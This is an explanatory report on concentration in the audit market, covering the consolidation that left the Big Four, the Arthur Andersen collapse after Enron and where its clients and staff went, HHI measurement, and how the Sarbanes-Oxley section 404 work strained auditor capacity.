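# Big Four audit concentration and auditor capacity after Arthur Andersen's collapse

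## The audit market and how its concentration is measured

The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the accounting firms that audit nearly all of the world's largest companies. There were five such firms until 2002, when a criminal indictment in the United States brought down Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron. In July of that year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), which made the audits of American public companies larger, so four firms had to do more work than five had done before. Concentration is the degree to which a few sellers hold a market. Auditor capacity is the hours of qualified staff, with the needed industry knowledge and geographic reach, that the firms can supply in a reporting season. Similar questions about concentration and capacity now arise for the few outside organisations that test frontier AI models.

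### What an audit is and who pays for it

A statutory audit is a legally required examination of a company's accounts by an outside accounting firm. In the United States, the requirement dates to the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Companies whose securities trade publicly must disclose full and accurate information and have an independent accountant audit their financial statements. The company's officers and directors prepare the accounts and are responsible for their content. *AS 1000*, the general standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB, the audit regulator that SOX created), requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, and then to issue a report expressing an opinion.

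Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but not a guarantee. Auditors of large companies cannot check every transaction, so they test samples, examine the company's controls and ask banks and customers to confirm balances. A competent audit can still miss a fraud in which several managers forge the evidence together. The assurance also covers only material misstatements, meaning those big or important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. At a company with billions in sales, a billion dollars of debt missing from the balance sheet is material, but an invoice for a few hundred dollars recorded in the wrong month is not.

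Shareholders, lenders and prospective investors rely on the audit opinion, and most of them have no other way to check the company's figures. In *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement of October 2022, Paul Munter of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described auditors as gatekeepers for investors. But the audited company chooses its auditor and pays the fee, usually through a committee of its own board. The arrangement is much the same in Britain, where Andrew Tyrie, as head of the competition authority, wrote to the government asking it to put these committees under firmer regulatory oversight (Tyrie (2019), in *CMA’s final report for statutory audit market study*).

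This arrangement makes the effects of competition among auditors harder to judge. In most markets, the buyer uses the product and benefits from more competition. An audit client may want a low fee, a quick job or an accommodating auditor, while the investors who depend on the audit want it to be thorough and rarely see enough of the work to know whether it was.

### From eight firms to five

Until the late 1980s eight firms, known as the Big Eight, audited most large American companies: Peat Marwick Mitchell, Arthur Andersen, Coopers & Lybrand, Ernst & Whinney, Price Waterhouse, Arthur Young, Touche Ross and Deloitte Haskins & Sells. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) required a study of how they had become the Big Four. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, then called the General Accounting Office, published the study as *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), which is the main source on the mergers.

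For decades the eight firms could not compete openly because the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the state boards of accountancy barred accountants from advertising, soliciting clients or bidding against one another. From the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Department of Justice and individual accountants challenged these bans in court, and the profession loosened them. Large companies still seldom changed auditors over price, according to GAO, but incumbents now had a reason to keep their fees competitive.

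The first big merger, in 1987, joined Peat Marwick Mitchell to KMG Main Hurdman, the American affiliate of the European firm Klynveld Main Goerdeler. None of the other seven large American firms had a European network like Klynveld's, and the new KPMG Peat Marwick became the largest accounting firm in the world. The number of large American firms stayed at eight. In 1989 six of the eight explored mergers with one another. In June Ernst & Whinney, fourth by US revenue, and Arthur Young, sixth, formed Ernst & Young (now EY), which became the largest firm at home and abroad. In August Deloitte Haskins & Sells and Touche Ross, seventh and eighth, formed Deloitte & Touche, which rose to third. Andersen and Price Waterhouse also planned to merge but called it off in September.

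Six firms remained, and that number did not change for eight years. In 1997 Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand announced a merger, and soon afterwards Ernst & Young and KPMG announced another. The Department of Justice and the European Commission opened studies of both. Ernst & Young and KPMG withdrew their plan, but Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand completed theirs in 1998 and became PricewaterhouseCoopers (now PwC), the second-largest firm. This left five firms, known as the Big Five. If both mergers had gone through, four firms would have remained in 1998 and three after Andersen's collapse.

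Partners at the merging firms gave GAO several reasons for merging. Their clients were expanding abroad, and a merger was the quickest way to fill gaps in a firm's network. Ernst & Whinney had offices around the Pacific Rim and Arthur Young did not, while Price Waterhouse was strong in South America and Coopers & Lybrand in Europe. Clients' businesses were also growing more complicated, so firms wanted industry expertise. Ernst & Whinney specialised in healthcare and Arthur Young in technology, while Price Waterhouse led the audit market in energy and Coopers & Lybrand led in telecommunications. Computer-based auditing and staff training were also expensive. A partnership cannot issue shares, so the money had to come from the partners, and a merged firm had more of them.

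Consulting was another motive for the mergers, and it later caused problems with auditor independence. Management consulting made up an average of 11% of revenue at the Big Eight in 1975 and 45% at the Big Five in 1998. Deloitte Haskins & Sells, for example, was strong in audit and tax, while Touche Ross was strong in consulting.

The emphasis on clients' needs deserves some caution because these explanations came from interested parties, in some cases more than a decade after the mergers, and GAO did not review the Justice Department's own antitrust analyses. The partners also cited their firms' rank among competitors, a motive that served the firms more than anyone else. The early mergers widened the gap between the largest and smallest firms, and the smallest feared that their foreign affiliates would leave for a bigger partner, so each merger gave the remaining small firms another reason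 to merge.

### Two ways to measure concentration

The four-firm concentration ratio is the combined market share of the four largest sellers. It is easy to calculate, but it does not show how those four divide the market. The ratio is 100% whether four firms hold 25% each or one holds 97% and three others hold 1% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) corrects for this by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding:

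HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Five equal firms have 20% each, so their index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. Four equal firms have 25% each, so theirs is 4 × 25² = 2,500. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and the market with the 97% firm scores 9,412. For any number of equal firms, the index is 10,000 divided by that number, so dividing 10,000 by an observed index gives the number of equal firms that would produce it.

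A merger between firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount. If a firm with a 20% share buys one with 5%, the index rises by 200.

GAO calculated both measures from *Who Audits America*, a directory of auditors and their clients. GAO weighted each audit firm by the total sales of the companies it audited and, separately, by the number of those companies.

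| | 1988 | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large audit firms | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Four-firm ratio, by clients' sales | 63% | 71% | 99% |
| Four-firm ratio, by number of clients | 51% | 65% | 78% |
| HHI, by clients' sales | about 1,344 | about 1,659 | 2,566 |
| Equal firms that would give the same HHI | 7.4 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

GAO printed the ratios and the 2002 index. It plotted the index for earlier years without printing the values, so the two approximate figures are sums of the squares of its rounded market shares.

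The two ratios differ because the large firms audit the large companies. By number of clients, a tiny company with a local auditor counts as much as a multinational. Hundreds of small audit firms served such tiny companies in 2002, and together they had 22% of the clients but 1% of the sales. The client count describes the choice of auditor across all public companies, while the sales figure gives more weight to companies where investors have more money at stake. For a multinational looking for an auditor, the sales figure is a much better guide to the available choice, because the Big Four audited roughly 97% of public companies with sales between $250 million and $5 billion, and almost all of the larger ones.

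The 2002 index of 2,566 is based on clients' sales, but it could also be misread, because GAO's note on the method mentions "public company clients", which might suggest a count of clients. The axis of GAO's chart is labelled "HHI (Sales)", and the firms' market shares confirm this. The four firms' shares of clients' sales were 34%, 24%, 23% and 18%. The squares of these shares are 1,156, 576, 529 and 324, which add up to 2,585, within rounding of the published figure. Their shares of client numbers were 22%, 21%, 19% and 16%, which give only about 1,540. Even if a single firm had held the whole of the remaining 22%, the index would have been only 2,026.

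Clients' sales are a stand-in for audit firms' own audit revenue, which economists would normally use. Fees tend to grow more slowly than client size, so weighting by sales probably overstates the Big Four's share. GAO's list of the 25 largest US accounting firms in 2002 allows a rough check. The Big Four earned about $9.4 billion of the $10.6 billion in audit and related revenue that the 25 firms reported, or 88%, and the corresponding HHI is just under 2,000. These revenues include work for private companies, and the list leaves out hundreds of small firms. As expected, the result falls between those from the two weightings, and concentration is still high.

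GAO's shares also show which events moved the index. The 1989 mergers joined four firms with shares of 7%, 8%, 9% and 11%, which added about 300 points however the firms were paired. That is nearly all of the rise between 1988 and 1997. On the 1997 shares, the merger that created PwC added between 416 and 570 points, taking the index past 2,000. The remaining 340 to 490 points up to 2,566 came with Andersen's disappearance, apart from any ordinary shifts in business between firms in the meantime. The PwC merger, which regulators had examined and allowed, therefore raised the index about as much as Andersen's collapse did. The merger that Ernst & Young and KPMG abandoned would have raised it to roughly 2,600 or higher four years before that collapse.

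### What the thresholds mean

The Justice Department and the FTC use the index in their guidelines for judging mergers. In the edition in force in 2002, a market below 1,000 was unconcentrated and one above 1,800 was highly concentrated. Firms in a highly concentrated market potentially had significant market power, which GAO defined as the ability to keep prices profitably above competitive levels for a significant period. The audit market, at 2,566, was well above the 1,800 threshold. The index by number of clients also exceeded 1,800 in every size band of companies with more than $100 million in sales, and was between 1,000 and 1,800 in the bands below.

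The threshold has changed twice since. The agencies raised it in 2010, making a merger presumptively illegal only if it left the index above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 edition returned to 1,800 and a rise of more than 100, figures that the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the part of that edition on concentration, traces to 1982. It also adds a test for any merger that creates a firm with more than 30% of the market and raises the index by more than 100. After the change of administration in 2025, the FTC's new chairman confirmed in a memo to staff, *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025), that the 2023 edition remained in effect. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a law firm's review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats it as current. The audit market of 2002 would exceed the threshold in every edition, though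 only narrowly in the 2010 one.

Exceeding the concentration thresholds does not prove that a merger is harmful. In the 1990s the Justice Department also considered whether new competitors could enter quickly and strongly enough, whether the merger brought savings the firms could not get otherwise, and whether one of the firms would fail without it. The merger that created PwC exceeded both thresholds then in use and still went ahead.

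GAO called the market for large company audits a "tight oligopoly", meaning that four firms hold more than 60% of the market and others face significant barriers to entry. Measured by clients' sales, the top four already held more than 60% in 1988, when there were still eight large firms and the other four audited 35%. Both 1988 and 2002 meet the market share part of the definition, which is a reason to prefer the HHI for tracking the change. Foreign regulators told GAO that their markets were similar, with the Big Four in 2002 auditing over 80% of public companies in Japan, at least 90% of listed companies in the Netherlands and virtually all major listed companies in Britain.

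Economists worry about tight oligopolies because a handful of sellers can more easily collude, either by secret agreement or by each watching the others and declining to undercut them. Yet many American industries had the same structure in the 1990s, including breakfast cereals, beer, airlines and locomotives, and GAO noted that people generally regard US markets as quite competitive. GAO concluded in 2003 that concentration showed a potential for market power, but it had found no evidence so far of impaired price competition. The merger guidelines offered little help in going further, because the market had gone from five firms to four through a criminal prosecution rather than a merger.

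## How Andersen's clients and staff were absorbed in 2002

In 2001 Arthur Andersen was the fourth-largest accounting firm in the United States, with over $9 billion in revenue worldwide and, by GAO's count, about 2,400 American public companies as audit clients. By September 2002 it audited none of them, and other firms had taken over the clients and hired many of the Andersen staff who had audited them.

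### From Enron's failure to the Supreme Court

Enron, a Houston energy trading company, was one of Andersen's largest clients. In 2000, it reportedly paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work. An Andersen partner who challenged Enron's accounts therefore risked losing more than the audit fee. Paul Chaney, an accounting professor quoted in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002), thought such payments raised questions about the firm's independence, although he could not show that they affected how investors treated Andersen's other clients.

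On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a net loss of $618 million for the third quarter, and the SEC opened an inquiry the next day. Larry Thompson, the Deputy Attorney General, set out the criminal allegations against Andersen at the Department of Justice's *News Conference* (2002). He said that Andersen began destroying Enron documents around 10 October, as it foresaw investigations and lawsuits. On 19 October Enron told Andersen that the SEC was examining its special-purpose entities, separate companies that Andersen had helped to set up and that disguised Enron's true condition. Senior Andersen managers discussed the inquiry on a conference call the next morning. On 23 October partners ordered staff in Houston to destroy Enron documents, working overtime if necessary, and the firm told its offices in Portland, Chicago and London to join in. The shredding apparently stopped only after the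 SEC served Andersen with a subpoena on 8 November.

Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. On 10 January 2002 Andersen disclosed that people in its Houston office had destroyed documents. A federal grand jury charged the firm with one count of obstruction of justice on 7 March, and the Justice Department unsealed the indictment on 14 March. Some accounts use the earlier date and some the later; ABC News' *Arthur Andersen Indicted in Enron Case* gives both. The indictment charged only the partnership, not any individual partner or employee.

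A jury convicted the firm on 15 June. Because the SEC does not accept audits from convicted felons, Andersen agreed to surrender its accounting licences and its right to practise before the SEC on 31 August, which ended its work for public companies. In October the judge imposed the maximum sentence the statute allowed, as Thompson noted with approval in the Department of Justice's *Statement by Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson* (2002). The sentence was a fine of $500,000 and five years' probation.

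The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction on 31 May 2005 in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The prosecution had relied on a law against "corruptly" persuading others to destroy documents to keep them from an official proceeding. Andersen's managers had told employees to follow the firm's document retention policy, which required the destruction of some papers. SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* explained that the firm knew at the time that an SEC investigation was imminent. Whether the managers had committed a crime depended on their state of mind, and the Court found that the trial judge's jury instructions had allowed a conviction without proof that they knew their actions were wrong. The Las Vegas Sun's *Supreme Court overturns Arthur Andersen conviction* (2005) quoted Chief Justice William Rehnquist's remark that it was "striking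 how little culpability the instructions required".

The justices did not find Andersen innocent, and prosecutors could have tried the firm again, but they dropped the case. About 200 of the 28,000 people who had worked for the firm in the United States remained.

The cause of Andersen's collapse appears to predate the guilty verdict of June 2002. Some clients had begun to leave in the last quarter of 2001, when the firm first came under suspicion, and GAO traced the mass departure of partners, staff and clients to the indictment, three months before the verdict. Accounting Today's *Andersen Conviction Reversed*, however, described the verdict as the event that effectively destroyed the firm.

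### Why an audit firm can collapse in weeks

The fine equaled about half an hour of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the legal penalty cannot explain the collapse. Andersen still called the criminal proceedings a "death penalty" on the day the department announced them (Yost, 2002). In a statement reprinted in Fox News' *Raw Data Statements by Arthur Andersen* (2002), the firm accused the government of a gross abuse of power. Precedent supported the firm's fears, though not its legal argument. CNN's *Criminal Charges Brought Against Arthur Andersen* (2002) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that no major financial services firm had survived a criminal indictment in the 212 years of American financial markets.

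Investors have to take an audit firm's opinion largely on trust in its name, whereas a manufacturer facing criminal charges still has its factories and goods that customers can test. The same Andersen team could do the same work in April 2002 as in April 2001 and produce an opinion worth less to the client, because the client's shareholders trusted it less.

Clients also had reason to leave even if they thought Andersen would win in court. A client that left had to pay a new auditor to learn its business, but one that stayed risked having to find a new auditor at short notice after a conviction, at the same time as every other remaining client. Each departure made this more likely because it left Andersen with less income to pay for its staff and its defence. Depositors face much the same choice in a bank run, when it makes sense to withdraw money even from a sound bank if enough others are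 doing so.

Andersen's partners owned the firm and also did its work. An audit partner has close relationships with particular clients and can take those relationships and a trained team to another firm. Andersen's partners had their own capital in the business and faced a growing number of lawsuits, so those who stayed longest risked losing the most. Rival firms had a strong reason to take them on because they brought fees.

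Andersen was looking for a merger partner when it was indicted. In Fox News' *Stanley Brand, Arthur Andersen's Attorney* (2002), the interviewer told the firm's lawyer that the charge would make a deal prohibitively difficult. A buyer of the whole firm could have inherited its legal liabilities, while a rival that hired its partners one office at a time could hope to avoid most of those liabilities. The indictment therefore made the firm much harder to sell whole without making its people less employable.

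The indictment certainly determined how fast Andersen fell, but it is less certain that the firm would have survived without it. Andersen also audited WorldCom, a telecommunications company whose accounting fraud came to light days after the verdict and whose bankruptcy was even larger than Enron's. An already weakened Andersen would have faced that scandal the same summer.

### What share prices showed about Andersen's reputation

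If investors valued Andersen's name, news of the shredding should have lowered the share prices of its other clients, which had nothing to do with Enron. Chaney and Kirk Philipich of Ohio State University tested this in *Shredded Reputation*, a study of the 284 Andersen clients in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies. In the three days after the news, according to Vanderbilt University, these clients lost 2% of their market value. Clients of Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost 4%.

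The university put the loss at $37.1 million, which makes sense only as an average per client, because two per cent of the combined value of 284 companies in that index would run to billions. If so, the total loss was about $10.5 billion.

Clients of the tainted Houston office should have suffered most from any loss of reputation, but the doubling for Houston may also have another cause. Houston is the centre of the American oil and gas industry, and investors had other reasons to mark down energy companies after Enron's failure. A three-day fall in share prices reflects all the news of those days, not just the news about the auditor. In 2008 Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree re-examined the episode in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* and argued that such confounding effects, not a loss of reputation, accounted for the fall.

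The 2% fall is therefore better read as an upper limit on the reputational damage in those three days than as a measure of it. The disagreement matters less for explaining Andersen's collapse, because boards of directors choose a company's auditor and could dismiss Andersen to protect themselves from criticism or lawsuits, whether or not their association with it had affected the share price.

### Where the clients went

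GAO used the same directory as for its concentration figures to track 1,085 former Andersen clients that changed auditor between 1 October 2001 and 31 December 2002. Of these, 938 (87%) moved to one of the Big Four, and the other 147 (13%) went to 52 smaller firms. Grant Thornton, the largest firm below the Big Four, took 45 of them, and BDO Seidman, the next largest, took 23. The remaining 79 went to 50 other firms.

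| Client's total assets | Clients tracked | To the Big Four | To other firms | Share to the Big Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $5 billion | 86 | 85 | 1 | 99% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 185 | 180 | 5 | 97% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 116 | 111 | 5 | 96% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 317 | 291 | 26 | 92% |
| Under $100 million | 381 | 271 | 110 | 71% |
| All | 1,085 | 938 | 147 | 87% |

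Global Crossing, which went to Grant Thornton, was the only Andersen client with more than $5 billion in assets that chose a smaller firm. The fibre-optic network operator had filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, so it is a poor example of a healthy multinational trying a smaller auditor. Grant Thornton's 45 new clients had average assets of $644 million, but the average would have been no more than about $545 million without Global Crossing. BDO Seidman's 23 new clients averaged $54 million.

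Smaller firms gained almost none of Andersen's business as measured by client assets. Clients that joined the Big Four had average assets of about $2.5 billion, compared with $309 million for those that went elsewhere. The Big Four ended up auditing about 98% of the 1,085 companies' combined assets of roughly $2.4 trillion.

Within the Big Four, Ernst & Young won the most clients, followed by KPMG, Deloitte and PwC. The order by average client size was almost the reverse. PwC's 159 new clients had average assets of $3.9 billion, compared with $1.5 billion for Ernst & Young's. Ernst & Young's new clients also covered the most industries, 49 of the 56 into which GAO could sort former Andersen clients.

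Small companies had more freedom to use a smaller firm, and of the 147 former Andersen clients that chose one, 110 had assets below $100 million. Still, 71% of Andersen's small clients moved to the Big Four, whereas about 42% of all small industrial companies in another GAO sample from 2002 had a Big Four auditor. The groups differ somewhat, because Andersen's small clients had already chosen a large firm once and may have been bigger or more ambitious than other companies in their size band. But the gap suggests that in 2002 the Big Four were willing to take on small clients as well as large ones.

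GAO's case study included only companies that had already switched auditors, so it cannot show whether every Andersen client found a new one or how long the search took. Its 1,085 companies are also fewer than half of the 2,400 clients Andersen had when it was indicted. Some of the rest may have merged, failed or stopped trading publicly, and others may have been too small for the directory to follow. If the missing companies were mostly small, the share of all Andersen clients that left the large firms was higher than 13%. The share of assets would barely change, because small companies hold little of the total.

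### How the staff moved with the clients

The four remaining firms could have taken on this much work without having enough staff to do it. Andersen had about 28,000 employees in the United States and an estimated 85,000 worldwide, according to Fox News' *Why Did the DOJ Indict the Entire Firm of Arthur Andersen* (2002). In 2002 the Big Four together had about 71,000 partners and professional staff in the United States. The comparison is rough, because Andersen's figure includes support staff and the Big Four's may already include some of its former employees. Even so, if the four firms had taken on Andersen's clients without its staff, they would have had to stretch their own staff considerably.

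Andersen sold most of its American operations in parts, and the buyers, which included KPMG, Ernst & Young, Deloitte and Grant Thornton, hired its teams. GAO found direct evidence of the effect on clients in its 2003 survey of large public companies. Of the 148 that replied, 34 were former Andersen clients, and half of those had moved to the firm their old Andersen partner had joined. The sample is small, but the 17 include only clients that followed the partner in charge. Others could have gained a familiar team at their new auditor, or simply an auditor with more staff, without following that partner.

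The market lost one of its five large firms without losing a fifth of its capacity because Andersen staff moved to other firms in the same months as their clients. They kept their knowledge of each client's business, which a new auditor usually has to build up in its first year. According to GAO, the remaining firms strengthened their position in industries where Andersen had been strong, so the number of firms with real expertise appeared not to fall in most industries.

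Some capacity left auditing. Protiviti, a new consulting business, hired more than 700 people from Andersen's internal audit and risk consulting practice. Former partners set up a tax firm, and other groups started consultancies. Many of these people had not worked on statutory audits, which limited the loss of audit capacity. Andersen's auditors could also have left the profession, but enough of them stayed because four firms with new clients wanted to hire them at once.

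Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, found that former Andersen clients with higher switching costs were more likely to follow their audit team to its new firm. Switching costs are the costs of bringing a new team up to date, and they tend to be high where operations are complicated. Companies with greater agency concerns, where managers' interests may differ from those of shareholders, were more likely to break with the old team. Outside investors in such companies have more need of a credible check on managers, which made an auditor with no connection to Andersen worth the extra expense.

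The pattern supports the idea that companies chose between a familiar audit team and a clean name, each with its own benefits. Many clients dropped the Andersen name but kept its people, which weakens the common reading of the episode as a mass rejection of Andersen's auditors. Blouin and colleagues found little sign that a clean break improved the accounts.

Some clients dismissed Andersen soon after Enron's bankruptcy, a few of them before finding a replacement, while many others waited until the courts had closed its audit practice. *An Examination of Auditor Choice using Evidence from Andersen's Demise* (2008) used 711 companies from Andersen's final client list to test whether leaving early signalled to investors that a company's reporting was sound. After the change of auditor, managers of companies that left early were more likely to restate past accounts voluntarily, while companies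 that left late more often had restatements imposed on them.

The researchers concluded that early leavers were trying to distance themselves from Andersen and the accounts it had approved, and that late leavers had lower-quality accounts. The difference between voluntary and forced restatements fits that view. But a company that restates its accounts, voluntarily or not, admits that the earlier ones were wrong, so leaving early did not mean that a company's accounts had been sound. Some late leavers may also have waited for practical reasons, such as high switching costs or a wish to see where their audit team would go.

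### The SEC's filing relief

On the day the Justice Department unsealed Andersen's indictment, the SEC (2002) announced temporary measures for the firm's clients. It kept every filing deadline but relaxed what a company had to file by that date. The measures applied only where Andersen had not signed its audit report by 14 March.

A company could keep Andersen but had to file a letter stating that Andersen had given it assurances about the firm's quality controls, the continuity of staff on the audit, access to experts in the national office and the availability of staff at Andersen's foreign affiliates. The list reflects where the SEC expected a collapsing firm to fail first. An audit of a multinational depends on people in many offices, so it could suffer if a few specialists resigned, even if the local team stayed.

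A company that could not get an Andersen report, or did not want one, could file unaudited accounts on time and replace them within 60 days with accounts audited by another firm. A domestic company with a December year-end had to file by 1 April 2002 and had until 31 May to supply the audited version. The SEC's *Requirements for Arthur Andersen LLP Auditing Clients* (2002) gave the equivalent dates for a foreign company as 1 July and 30 August. Companies could also file quarterly accounts without the usual auditor's review, and had to amend them only if a later review changed the figures.

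The SEC gave no such latitude to companies that were not yet filing regular reports, such as those selling shares to the public for the first time. They still needed audited accounts. The temporary rules did not change legal liability for misleading filings, and they expired on 31 December 2002. Harvey Pitt, the SEC's chairman, predicted minimal disruption when the SEC (2002) released the full rules on 18 March.

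The timing of the indictment helped his prediction. By mid-March, auditors had finished or nearly finished much of their work on accounts for 2001, and new auditors had most of the year to prepare for the next set. An indictment in early January would have sent Andersen's clients to the other four firms during their busiest weeks of the year. The SEC's 60 days of relief might then have been too short, because it could spread the work over two more months but could not increase the number of auditors.

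By the time Andersen surrendered its licences, it had lost about two-thirds of its American employees, not all of whom had joined another audit firm. Companies that changed auditor paid to bring new teams up to date, and some smaller ones lost the large-firm name that investors and underwriters preferred. GAO identified several industries, including petroleum and coal products, communications and metals, where a company that wanted an auditor with industry expertise might now have fewer to choose from.

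GAO reported in July 2003 that it had found no evidence that consolidation among audit firms had directly affected securities markets or companies' ability to raise capital. This is weak evidence of no effect, because GAO also found no research that addressed the question directly. The finding covers the earlier mergers as well as Andersen's collapse. It is still enough to rule out the breakdown in financial reporting that some had feared in March 2002.

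### What the Justice Department considered

One of those fears came up at the news conference on 14 March, when a reporter pointed out that about 2,300 public companies used Andersen and asked whether the department had considered the stability of financial markets. Thompson answered that it had considered a number of factors and that serious crimes should have serious consequences. He had earlier said that prosecutors charging an organisation weigh the seriousness of the offence, the firm's past conduct, how far the wrongdoing had spread and the need to deter others. Competition among auditors was not on his list, though he did not present the list as complete.

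Thompson also declined to say whether the department had consulted the SEC. The SEC had some warning, because it had its relief ready that day and had already obtained assurances from Andersen. That warning may not have come from prosecutors, since the threat of an indictment was already public and Fox News reported that Andersen's employees had protested outside the department beforehand.

It is also unclear from GAO's 2003 study whether, or how far, prosecutors consulted the Justice Department's Antitrust Division before they indicted Andersen. The division had examined the merger that created PwC, which raised the HHI about as much as Andersen's collapse did. Officials from the Antitrust and Criminal Divisions responded to a draft of the study with further information, and GAO revised its description of how the department had considered competition, but the uncertainty about consultation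 remained.

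## Sarbanes-Oxley and the shortage of auditor hours

On 30 July 2002, a month before Andersen gave up its licences, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404(b) created most of the act's extra audit hours by requiring auditors to examine a company's internal controls as well as its accounts. Other provisions added fewer hours but restricted which firms and people could do the work.

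### New rules for auditors

Before 2002 the auditors of American public companies largely regulated themselves. Their professional institute wrote the auditing standards, and the firms reviewed one another's work. The Act moved both tasks to the PCAOB, a private non-profit corporation whose board is appointed by the SEC and whose budget comes from a levy on public companies. An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a US public company. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and other firms at least once every three years, and it can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. An annual inspection costs a Big Four firm little compared with its revenue, but a local firm with two public clients has to recover the cost of registration and inspection from those two.

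Section 201 of the Act bars a firm from selling certain services to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit and legal services. The ban was partly a response to Andersen's consulting work for Enron. Tax advice remained legal if the client's audit committee approved it in advance.

Two further rules apply to individuals. The lead partner on an audit and the partner who reviews the work must hand over after five years. The profession's own limit for lead partners had been seven. A new partner takes time to learn the client's business, and an office with only one partner who knows insurance, for example, has to bring in another from elsewhere. The cooling-off rule bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive, finance chief or head of accounting worked on the company's audit for that firm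 within the previous year. Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen auditor. These independence rules narrow a large company's choice among four firms, but they take up few auditor hours compared with section 404.

Section 404(a) requires a company's managers to report each year on whether its internal controls over financial reporting work, and 404(b) requires the company's auditor to give its own opinion. An internal control is any routine that prevents or catches errors in the accounts, such as a rule that one employee approves a payment and another sends it. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act had required public companies to maintain such controls since 1977, but many companies first wrote theirs down in 2004, according to the PCAOB's *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005). In a November 2005 speech, *Panel on Sarbanes-Oxley Act Compliance*,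 a PCAOB board member called section 404 the "biggest change in the auditor's work in 70 years". Outside banking, which already had a similar law, almost nobody had tested controls in order to give a separate opinion on them.

### The steps of an internal control audit

The PCAOB adopted its first rules for auditing internal controls, Auditing Standard No. 2, on 9 March 2004. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004) followed on 17 June, five months before the end of the first financial years the standard covered. The standard, published in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004), required auditors to give one new opinion on management's assessment of the controls and another on the controls themselves, in addition to the usual opinion on the accounts.

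The auditor had to obtain reasonable assurance that the company had no material weakness. A material weakness is a flaw in the controls that creates at least a reasonable possibility that the company would not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. The standard divided the work into six stages, which could overlap.

The auditor first planned the work by considering the company's industry, recent changes in its business, known flaws and the number of its locations. At every site large enough to matter on its own, the auditor had to test the controls over all significant accounts. At a smaller site with one risky activity, such as foreign exchange trading, the auditor had to test only the controls over that activity. Where many small sites added up to a material sum, the auditor tested company-wide controls or, if the company had none, controls at some of the sites. A company with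 dozens of separately run divisions therefore needed many more audit hours than a company with the same sales and one head office.

In the second stage, the auditor evaluated management's assessment by reviewing which controls the managers had chosen to test, what they had documented and what they had found. Managers could not count the auditor's tests as part of their assessment, so the company and its auditor often tested the same control separately.

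In the third stage the auditor worked out how transactions reached the accounts and where an error or fraud could enter. For each major class of transactions, the auditor had to perform at least one walkthrough, following a transaction from its origin through the company's systems to the financial reports. A retailer with large sales both in shops and online needed a walkthrough for each. At each important point the auditor questioned the staff who did the work, asking, among other things, what they did when they found an error and whether anyone had asked them to override a control.

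The fourth stage tested the controls' design, meaning whether they would catch a material error if everyone followed them. The fifth tested their operation, meaning whether people did follow them. The standard illustrates the effort involved with the example of a company whose customers send payments to a bank. The company's software matches each payment to a customer's account and lists any it cannot match on a daily exception report, which an employee usually clears the next business day.

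To test one routine for matching customer payments, the auditor tests both the software and the employee who clears the daily exception reports. For the software, the auditor checks that nobody has changed the program and then follows a single payment through it, because the program treats every payment the same way. The employee's work takes longer to test. The auditor asks how the employee clears the reports, watches the employee clear one day's report with four exceptions, and repeats the employee's checks for 25 daily reports from January to September. The auditor then looks through the later reports to confirm that the routine continued until the end of the year.

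In the last stage, the auditor judged how likely any flaw was to let a misstatement through and how large the misstatement could be, then formed an opinion. If the company argued that another control made up for the flaw, the auditor had to test that control too. A single material weakness meant an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the accounts contained no error.

### Where the extra hours came from

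An auditor who examines only the accounts can often spend little time on the controls. If a company buys three buildings in a year, reading three contracts is quicker than testing how the company approves purchases. In a similar example in the standard, an auditor doing an ordinary audit might need only to check the balances of fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, directly if there were few transactions and little risk. In an internal control audit, the same accounts counted as significant because they were large, so the auditor also had to test the controls.

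The auditor also had to gather evidence on the controls over every significant account each year, and could not rely on last year's results alone. The auditor could use some of the tests done by the company's internal audit staff, but the auditor's own work had to supply the "principal evidence" for the opinion, and auditors had to carry out the walkthroughs themselves.

Timing made the shortage worse. The opinion described the controls as they stood on the last day of the company's financial year. Auditors could test routine controls in the summer and check later that they had not changed, but the standard called for testing controls over unusual transactions and difficult estimates at or near the year-end. Some controls over the preparation of annual accounts operate only in the month after the year-end. Most American companies end their year in December, so this work fell in the weeks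 when auditors were already busiest.

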